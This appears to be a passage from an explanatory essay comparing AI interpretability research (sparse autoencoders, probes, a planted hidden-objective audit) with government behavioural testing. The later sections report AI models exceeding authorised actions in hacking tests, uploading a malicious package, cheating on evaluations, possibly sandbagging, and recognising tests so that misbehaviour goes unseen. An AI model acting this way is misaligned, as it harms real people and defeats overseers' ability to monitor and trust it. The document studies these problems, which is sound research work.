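The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the penalty that keeps most features at zero. The penalty includes the length of the direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because a strength of 0.1 with a direction of length 100 adds exactly as much to the reconstruction as a strength of 10 with a direction of length 1. If the penalty counted only the strengths, the autoencoder could cut it a hundredfold by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making any feature active less often.

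This formula doesn't measure whether a person can understand the features or whether the model uses them. Templeton and colleagues found that features tended to be easier to understand when the loss was lower, but they called the loss an imperfect measure and had little confidence that it was the best one.

### What Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet

The team trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activity from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activity.

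About 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning that they were not active once in a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million live features, so Amodei's 2025 figure of more than 30 million for this model seems to include the dead ones, though some dead features may represent concepts too rare to appear in the sample.

Templeton and colleagues checked a few features closely by having a second model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 pieces of text that activated each one. Almost everything that strongly activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature was about the bridge. Other bridges and monuments also activated it, but more weakly. Pictures of the bridge activated it too, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The team had picked these features because their meanings were straightforward, so the results don't show how many other features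 are as clear.

The features could also reveal intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then turned off each active feature in turn to see how much less the model favoured Sacramento over Albany. The five features that mattered most represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. When the researchers asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California feature made little difference, as it should. They admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked and that the method turned up nothing interesting on some other prompts.

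Other features concerned insecure code, bias, flattery, deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. The researchers could change the model's behaviour by strengthening or suppressing them. But a model trained on many stories about betrayal will have a feature for betrayal, whether or not it tends to betray people. When the researchers asked the model how it felt, the active features included one for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The researchers warned that this did not imply malicious goals, since the same feature might be active when the model explains that it was trained to be harmless.

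Anthropic's researchers hoped interpretability might one day be a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that seemed safe in training would stay safe in use. They were still far from that goal. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported that the team had probably found only a tiny fraction of the features in the one layer it studied, and that finding all of them in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude had. The researchers also thought the model spread some features across several layers, so an autoencoder trained on one layer could not properly capture them.

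### A simple probe does better

The Anthropic team had briefly compared its features with simple probes built from the same few examples. The features usually did better, but the team left open whether this would matter in practice. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had put a lot of work into autoencoders themselves, published a much harder comparison. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already be able to do something useful that simpler methods could not.

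The team chose the task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. A probe trained for this can mistakenly learn an accidental pattern in its training examples, such as a type of punctuation. The team expected that a detector using only a few meaningful features would avoid this mistake and so work better on unfamiliar requests.

The researchers used Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters. They trained the detectors on 4,046 requests, then checked them on 1,014 others of the same kind and 3,850 from different sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some harmless requests contained alarming text but asked the model only to count the words in it or repeat it in capitals.

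The team scored each detector by how often it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar requests and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Detectors that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples well. With about 20 features, they did almost perfectly on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

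The team also trained probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ instead of the original activity h. This lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests.

The autoencoder did help the team find misleading patterns in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and it separated them well because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this pattern and others like it, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders.

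Smith and colleagues were not sure why the autoencoders had done worse. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn it. They said this result alone would not have made them change their plans, but other groups had found similar weaknesses when using autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. The team gave autoencoder research lower priority and suggested the field had invested too much in it. They no longer expected the tools to transform interpretability, though they did not call them useless.

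Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on many more datasets. Autoencoders rarely outperformed other methods, and when they seemed to help, simpler methods could usually do about as well. The informal *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how the researchers repeatedly mistook results for promising ones until they found a strong enough method to compare them with. They had wanted autoencoders to do better, which makes the result more convincing.

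A later test suggests that an autoencoder can reconstruct data accurately while missing most of its true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, listed on ICML's 2026 site, used artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four types of autoencoder tested accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. Those percentages don't transfer directly to Claude, whose activity is not artificial data. Still, the 65 per cent that Anthropic reported for Claude 3 Sonnet is weak evidence that its autoencoders had found the concepts the model uses.

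### Four teams look for a hidden objective

Anthropic reported a success in the same month as DeepMind's negative result, and Amodei soon cited it as evidence of progress. Samuel Marks and colleagues had given a language model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Olah's group had played a similar game with image classifiers in 2019.

The hidden objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Anthropic trained the model on invented documents about mistakes that reward models make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit some of these mistakes. The model also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

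None of the teams knew what the objective was. Three could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose the objective.

This result is weaker evidence for the value of looking inside the model than it first appears. The three successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth had neither, so the result cannot show which advantage mattered. Simply searching the training data by meaning worked well, which one of the researchers later gave as a reason to be less impressed by what the autoencoder had achieved. The fairest comparison would have included a team with the training data but no access to the internals.

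The exercise shows that auditors can find at least one fairly subtle objective without being told what it is, and DeepMind's researchers later praised it as a test of real understanding. But Anthropic had planted the objective, and the teams knew they were being tested. They had no model without a planted objective to examine, so the result doesn't show how often they would have raised a false alarm. Anthropic had also taught the objective through documents that described it, which left traces in the training data that a goal arising by accident might not leave.

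### Why catching 95 per cent of known cases is not enough

Suppose a company goes much further than this and plants deceptive goals in 200 models. It builds a detector that reads the models' internal activity and catches 95 per cent of them, but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy models. This might seem to meet Anthropic's 2027 goal of reliably detecting most model problems. The company then scans a new model that it thinks has a 10 per cent chance of being deceptive, and the detector does not flag it.

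If any deception in the new model resembles the planted kind, passing the scan is very reassuring. The chance that the model is deceptive and passes is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the chance that it is not deceptive and passes is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. If it passes, the chance that it is deceptive is therefore 0.005 ÷ 0.860, or about 0.6 per cent.

But a deceptive goal that arises naturally may work differently inside the model, and the detector might catch only 20 per cent of such cases. The chance that the model is deceptive and passes would then be 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. The chance that it is deceptive given that it has passed would be 0.08 ÷ 0.935, or about 8.6 per cent, only slightly below the 10 per cent the company started with.

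The company cannot tell which calculation applies, because it does not know how well the detector works on faults that nobody has found. Planting 20,000 more goals of the same kind would make the 95 per cent figure more precise but would not help with this. Planting more varied goals would help somewhat, but only with kinds of deception that someone had thought of. DeepMind's experiment shows how easily results on familiar cases can mislead. Its autoencoder's reconstructions looked almost as good as the original activity until the team tried unfamiliar requests.

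Retraining models until they pass could teach some of them to avoid detection while remaining deceptive, as Amodei had warned. Even if the detector caught 95 per cent of every kind of deception, it would have only about a 36 per cent chance of catching every one of 20 deceptive models.

### Nanda's change of mind

Neel Nanda, who had collected 19 theories of how interpretability might reduce risk, came to doubt the most ambitious of them in 2025. Prompted by Amodei's essay, he explained publicly why he no longer believed that interpretability was the way to make sure an advanced AI was not deceiving people. The idea is attractive because a clever AI can say whatever its makers want to hear, while faking its internal activity looks much harder.

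Nanda thought that supporters of the argument were holding behavioural testing to a stricter standard than interpretability. Researchers' tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and there are no known correct answers to check the results against. Models also contain a huge number of messy rules for special cases, alongside the tidy mechanisms that researchers like to publish. Finding no deception means little unless researchers understand enough of the model, and Nanda did not know whether 90 per cent would be enough, or 99.99. A sufficiently clever AI might also learn to arrange its internal activity so that the tools could not read it.

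Nanda was talking about systems far more intelligent than people, and he did not think behavioural tests would be reliable for those either. By reliable he meant something like a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. He was more hopeful about the powerful but less extreme systems likely to come first. He also acknowledged that forecasting research is hard, and he made a potentially important exception for a future in which huge numbers of AI researchers work on the problem.

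*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that year, "This idea that we could fully understand the model hasn't really panned out." Wiblin, who interviewed him, wrote that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

Nanda still wanted interpretability as one layer of defence. A probe takes very little compute to run, so a company could run one on every conversation and send the suspicious ones to a slower and more accurate test. Even a mediocre tool helps if it makes different mistakes from the other checks. If behavioural tests miss 10 per cent of deceptive models and a probe misses half of those, 5 per cent get past both. But if the probe misses all the models that the tests miss, 10 per cent still get past.

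### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

On 1 December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the researchers were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. Most existing interpretability methods could not handle current models' long chains of reasoning and use of tools. These models had also begun to show behaviour worth studying, such as scheming and cheating on tasks.

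The team would now start with a problem that mattered for the safety of advanced AI and choose a measurable task on current models as a proxy for it. They would try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading a model's written reasoning, and use complicated ones only if those failed. They accepted that much of this was not mechanistic interpretability, but thought the label was unimportant.

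The Google DeepMind researchers had spent much of 2024 getting autoencoders to reconstruct a model's activity more accurately with fewer features. They felt that the first six months had taught them little about whether the tools would make models understandable. Testing autoencoders on practical tasks had taught them far more. They concluded that autoencoders are good at finding things nobody thought to look for, such as the hidden objective in Anthropic's exercise, and that researchers who already know what they want to study should collect examples of it and use a simpler method. When Anthropic's researchers wanted to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, for instance, a direction they derived from a single pair of prompts worked at least as well as autoencoder features.

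Measurable tasks can mislead too. The team gave the example of a lie detector that does very well on a benchmark because it recognises a model's explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", but fails on a model that deceives more strategically. The researchers wanted people to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal the task stood for.

That August, Potts had recommended that interpretability researchers win over sceptical academics by working on problems people care about and diversifying away from AI safety. DeepMind's team was now working on such problems, but it tied its work more closely to safety and was willing to give up interpretability where something else worked better.

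### The case for still trying to understand everything

Leo Gao of OpenAI disagreed with the change of direction. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), he gave his personal view that researchers should still aim to understand neural networks completely. He compared the alternatives to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and the programmer can be misled for hours. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

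He also argued that future AI will probably be very different from today's. Knowing why a safety method works gives people some idea of when it will stop working. Without that knowledge, they may get no warning. This is a good objection to relying on the detector in the example above, because its makers know how often it catches planted faults but may not know what it is detecting.

Gao argued that ambitious work does have a way to measure progress. Researchers can replace a model's activity with what their explanation predicts and see how much worse the model performs. On the strictest tests of this kind, he wrote, every existing method scores zero. He took this as evidence that the field had plenty of room to improve, although a sceptic could reasonably infer that full understanding is very far away.

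Gao thought there had been real progress. The 2022 account of how GPT-2 small picks a name involved 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not explain the MLP layers. His team at OpenAI had since explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and someone could fully understand many of these circuits in a day. However, the team had done this by training new models designed to have few connections. Gao expected the method to extend to existing models but had not shown that it did. His next target was an understandable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

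One commenter called full understanding unattainable, because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even to answer one question about the model, with unlimited time, that person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidated the answer. The commenter had once hoped for strong arguments that fell short of proof, but had become less optimistic because some attention heads take over when others are disabled and some push against the right answer, as the GPT-2 study had found.

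Even so, the commenter wanted ambitious research to continue as part of a varied portfolio. DeepMind's team also called it one bet among several, so the disagreement was mainly about how many people should work on it. Another comment, *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, argued that abandoning ambitious research would mean losing the guarantees that full understanding might provide, such as an assurance that a model is honestly reporting its beliefs. The commenter could not see how pragmatic work would provide them. Nanda replied, in effect, that nobody was going to get such guarantees anyway.

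### Internal evidence in system cards

A system card is a document describing a new model and the tests its developer ran on it. By 2026 Anthropic's system cards regularly included evidence from inside its models, so interpretability had become part of how the company assessed its products. The most detailed early example was the card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as its most capable frontier model at the time.

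*Section 4a*, an outside summary of part of the card, reports that Anthropic's researchers regularly found internal signs of rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation while the model was doing something it should not, sometimes with no hint of them in its written reasoning. Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing, in which interpretability researchers took part, before staff could use the model in tools that let it act on its own.

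The card's tools varied in how much they could prove. Anthropic's researchers used sparse autoencoders and also derived directions for emotions from stories about characters who felt them. According to another part of the summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, strengthening positive emotions made the model take more destructive actions, and strengthening negative ones made it take fewer. This is evidence of cause and effect because the researchers changed the model's activity and saw its behaviour change.

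The activation verbaliser, a version of the model that Anthropic had trained to describe internal activity in ordinary English, was a less certain tool. It may confabulate, so Anthropic counted a concept as solid evidence only if the descriptions mentioned it consistently at several points in the text. This guards against random errors but not against a mistake the tool makes every time. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on a personal blog, objects that a tool like this can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor.

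Anthropic did not present any of this as proof of safety. Its researchers found no coherent misaligned goals in Mythos Preview, but the company still considered the risks more than negligible. In the card for a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. "Aware" is a strong word for this evidence, because the company's researchers had warned in 2024 that an active feature for an idea does not show how the model is using the idea. A model might represent a rule because it is knowingly breaking the rule or because it is working out whether the rule applies.

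Outsiders could later roughly check these assessments against the behavior of Mythos 5. Anthropic investigated several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In one, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier system cards, but considered the incidents more serious than anything in them. It had therefore identified the right kind of problem from evidence inside and outside the models, but not how bad the problem could get.

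### False confidence

The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists false confidence among the main dangers of interpretability. In one hypothetical example, a team examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and reports no circuit for deception, but the circuit could be in the other 70 per cent. In another, a team checks the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds nothing alarming, because the features responsible have harmless-looking descriptions.

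In practice, the first team probably wouldn't know that it had covered 30 per cent. Barez and colleagues ask readers to assume that someone can measure this, but they also say it is unclear how much a simplified explanation of a network leaves out. When a company reports how many features it examined, the public learns how hard the company looked but still can't tell how much of the model it understands.

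They add that finding no deception in an autoencoder does not rule it out in the model, which may compute things differently. Removing a circuit that is found may also be inconclusive, because a backup can take its place. They point out that many interpretability researchers have assumed that understanding models makes them safer, and call this assumption "largely untested".

A laboratory therefore cannot use these tools to guarantee that a model is safe. It can say that a probe that takes little compute detects some kinds of harmful request very well, at least on the data its researchers tried. It can also say that examining a model's internals sometimes reveals a problem that reading its output does not, and that auditors have found an objective that colleagues planted in a model. But failing to find deception with these tools does not show that a model is free of it, and nobody knows how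 to turn the results so far into a percentage that would apply to unseen dangers.

### What frankness cost

Critics made use of the negative results. Two months after DeepMind's researchers said they were giving autoencoders lower priority, Hendrycks and Hiscott cited the decision in an article attacking mechanistic interpretability. The newsletter version of the article overstated the decision.

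Frankness seems to have helped the field's reputation among researchers more than it hurt it. Kantamneni, Nanda and colleagues had decided that "a rigorous negative is still an important contribution", and ICML accepted their paper for its main programme in 2025. The mechanistic interpretability workshop continued to grow in 2026, which is weak evidence of quality but hard to reconcile with a collapse in the field's reputation.

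Publishing the results did no obvious harm in Washington either. Four months later, the White House recommended funding interpretability on the grounds that people did not understand how advanced models work. The failure of a promising tool would have given officials no reason to drop that argument, but a company that had told them it could already scan models for deception would have been in a much more awkward position.

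Frankness also makes a researcher's positive claims easier to believe. When Smith and colleagues reported that simple probes worked extremely well, they were praising a competitor to the method they had spent much of the previous year developing. Nanda had at first thought Amodei was claiming that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception. When he reread the essay and saw that it did not go that far, he publicly corrected his post and apologised.

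## A comparison: credibility gained by testing models from outside

The British government was building an institute around behavioural testing while interpretability researchers argued over what their tools could prove. If behavioural tests had already persuaded officials that AI safety was serious, interpretability may have done little more to persuade them. Both kinds of research also gained attention when people had new reasons to worry about AI itself.

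### ChatGPT, the warnings of 2023 and a testing institute

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Later that month he and Yoshua Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety had organised it, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too.

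Hinton and Bengio had won computing's highest award for their work on neural networks, so other researchers could not easily dismiss them as outsiders. Hinton said he had thought machines cleverer than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. Bengio said that ChatGPT's abilities had made him expect human-level AI much sooner. In their best-known explanations for changing their minds, neither mentioned a discovery about what happens inside a model.

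The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Testing was its main work from the start. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology.

These dates make it unlikely that interpretability was a main cause of the institute's founding. Anthropic did not publish features from a commercial model until May 2024, when the institute was six months old. The papers on induction heads and on how GPT-2 small picks a name came out earlier, but few ministers would have heard of the details they covered. Academics had more time to notice interpretability, so it could have mattered more to them.

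### What surveys and paper counts can separate

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked people who publish at leading machine learning conferences whether society should give AI safety research more priority. About half said yes in 2016, 69 per cent in the summer of 2022 and about 70 per cent in the autumn of 2023. Nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT and the public warnings, which suggests that those events were not what won researchers over. The figures are rough, since fewer than one in five of those invited in 2022 and 2023 replied.

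Distill published the Circuits articles between the first two surveys, but OpenAI also released GPT-2 and GPT-3 in those years, and AI Impacts did not ask respondents what had changed their minds. The question's examples of safety research also included both making machine learning easier for people to interpret and studying long-term existential risks, so a professor who admired interpretability but dismissed the rest could still have said yes.

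Counts of papers have a similar weakness. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that the number of AI safety papers published each year roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, although they were still only about 2 per cent of AI research. A breakdown by topic could show whether interpretability grew first, but not whether it drew people to the other topics or whether worry about AI increased work on all of them.

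Several insiders who commented on Transformer's article about the field's insularity offered anecdotes about how people had entered the field. One recalled a surge of mechanistic interpretability teams joining AI Safety Camp, a research programme, in 2021. Another said that training programmes had recruited mostly from rationalist and effective altruist circles before ChatGPT, but now looked elsewhere. A third credited AISI with drawing in traditional academics, partly through a £15 million grant scheme that had money for only half the projects its organisers wanted to support. If these accounts are right, interpretability attracted people already close to the field, while chatbots and public money brought in more outsiders.

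### Zero Energy

AISI's recent hacking tests show what officials can learn from behavioural testing. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and then built networks that were harder to attack.

The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The testers give a model only an objective, which is to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator who controls the research systems. The model starts on a computer connected to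 the network, with no login details.

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, is quoted as saying in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

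The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the main protections in Windows, and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as computers inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking through the outer ones. But AISI thought that better software around the models, a bigger budget or human help could improve the results, which it called "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

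### Why officials could act on the result

In advice published alongside the test, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. He expected models that anyone can download to have similar abilities during 2027. He also warned against concluding that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a competent security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he admitted only the urgency of the advice was new.

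Haigh could give this advice without knowing anything about the models' features or circuits. One success was enough to show that the ability existed, and organisations needed to defend against it however the models had acquired it. The older model's failures showed how quickly the ability had appeared, and the cost showed how many attackers could afford it. Organisations already employed people to patch their systems.

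If Anthropic or OpenAI had instead found a feature for stealing administrators' passwords, that would not have shown that the model could steal them, so Haigh would not have known whether to tell anyone to act.

Behavioural results can mislead too. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had run five leading models 475 times each and that all five had tried to cheat, for instance by looking up answers online. AISI warned that this can make a model look more capable than it is, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). But testers can often find and block such shortcuts, and AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access.

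Companies can also act on such findings, since their engineers know how to respond to a working attack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American government's testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

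### What the prime minister said

On 30 November, the day before AISI published the Zero Energy result, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on keeping AI under human control. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, recent conversations with AISI and the leaders of AI companies had led him to think that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

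This is much closer to the kind of evidence missing for interpretability, because a politician named the people who had informed him about a danger and then acted to address it.

Still, Burnham's account does not isolate the effect of testing. He told the same committee that attackers had used AI tools against Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which had taken some services offline the week before. He had also spoken to Dario Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the letter he asked AISI's directors to publish said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham had to trust the directors on this, because it was a judgement about safety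 research as a whole and not just a report of test scores.

Three years of testing had probably helped AISI earn that trust. When it published its first trends report in December 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised it for putting "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of the government's thinking, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Machine learning researchers had criticised the early alignment writers for speculating. Behavioural testing gave ministers measurements they could cite instead, such as the rise in models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025.

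However, test results do not persuade every government to restrain AI. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that the former CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, has about an eighth of AISI's budget. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### When a model suspects a test

A break-in is good evidence of what a model can do. Governments also want to know how a model will behave when it detects no monitoring, and behavioural tests are becoming less informative about that.

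On 2 December, the day after the Zero Energy report, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a study of whether people can still catch AI agents that misbehave. It concludes that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

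The 96 per cent comes from a single test. It counts the runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not it concluded that it was or changed its behaviour. The figure still worries people because such suspicion could hide bad behaviour from testers. Suppose a model would break its rules in 20 per cent of real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 80 per cent of test runs, the testers will see violations in only 4 per cent of runs. If it is suspicious in 96 per cent, they will see violations in fewer than 1 per cent and may well approve the model.

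Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that during AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorised in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. When AISI's researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour in tests seriously even when a model seems to think that nothing is real.

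Tests of ability have the same asymmetry. A model cannot fake a successful break-in on a properly designed network, but it could fail on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Anthropic's 2026 risk report suggests that a model might do this to improve its chances of release or to attract less monitoring, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

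It is less clear how much test awareness distorts results in practice. In a November 2026 study, OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real coding sessions examined, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports. This suggests that the models can often tell tests from real use. Yet OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, to the company's surprise, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. The test still helped OpenAI compare models, because those that scored better on it also tended to behave better in real use.

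### What internal evidence could add

Since awareness of being tested can apparently change behaviour in either direction, testers need a way to find out how it affected a particular result. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers examined the July incident, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. Either would produce the same good behaviour in the test. Researchers might be able to tell them apart by reading and suppressing the model's awareness, as Anthropic had tried to do with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

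This is the best argument for interpretability in the comparison with testing. Reading what the model writes is a poor substitute, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Written reasoning can even mislead the reader. In one simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 per cent of the violations when it checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions, and 51 per cent when it also received GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning.

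Anthropic has begun to measure silent awareness. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scored from 1 to 10 how far the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence links awareness to something the model did. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 per cent of transcripts, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 36 per cent. The LessWrong user cheema welcomed the effort, but objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) that the company gave little or no estimate of whether awareness had made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot work out how to correct the audit's results.

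The score also depends on how accurate the tools are, since they could confuse a passage about exams with the model's belief that it is taking one. Behavioural tests are becoming weaker, which is a reason to want better tools but doesn't make the existing ones more accurate.

Testers can also make their tests more realistic and study how models behave in real use, and OpenAI is doing both. But it warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. Outside testers are also short of time and computing power. Some said in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Axios, 2026). If convincing tests become too slow or expensive to build, governments will have a stronger reason to fund interpretability, even if its tools are no more reliable than they are now.
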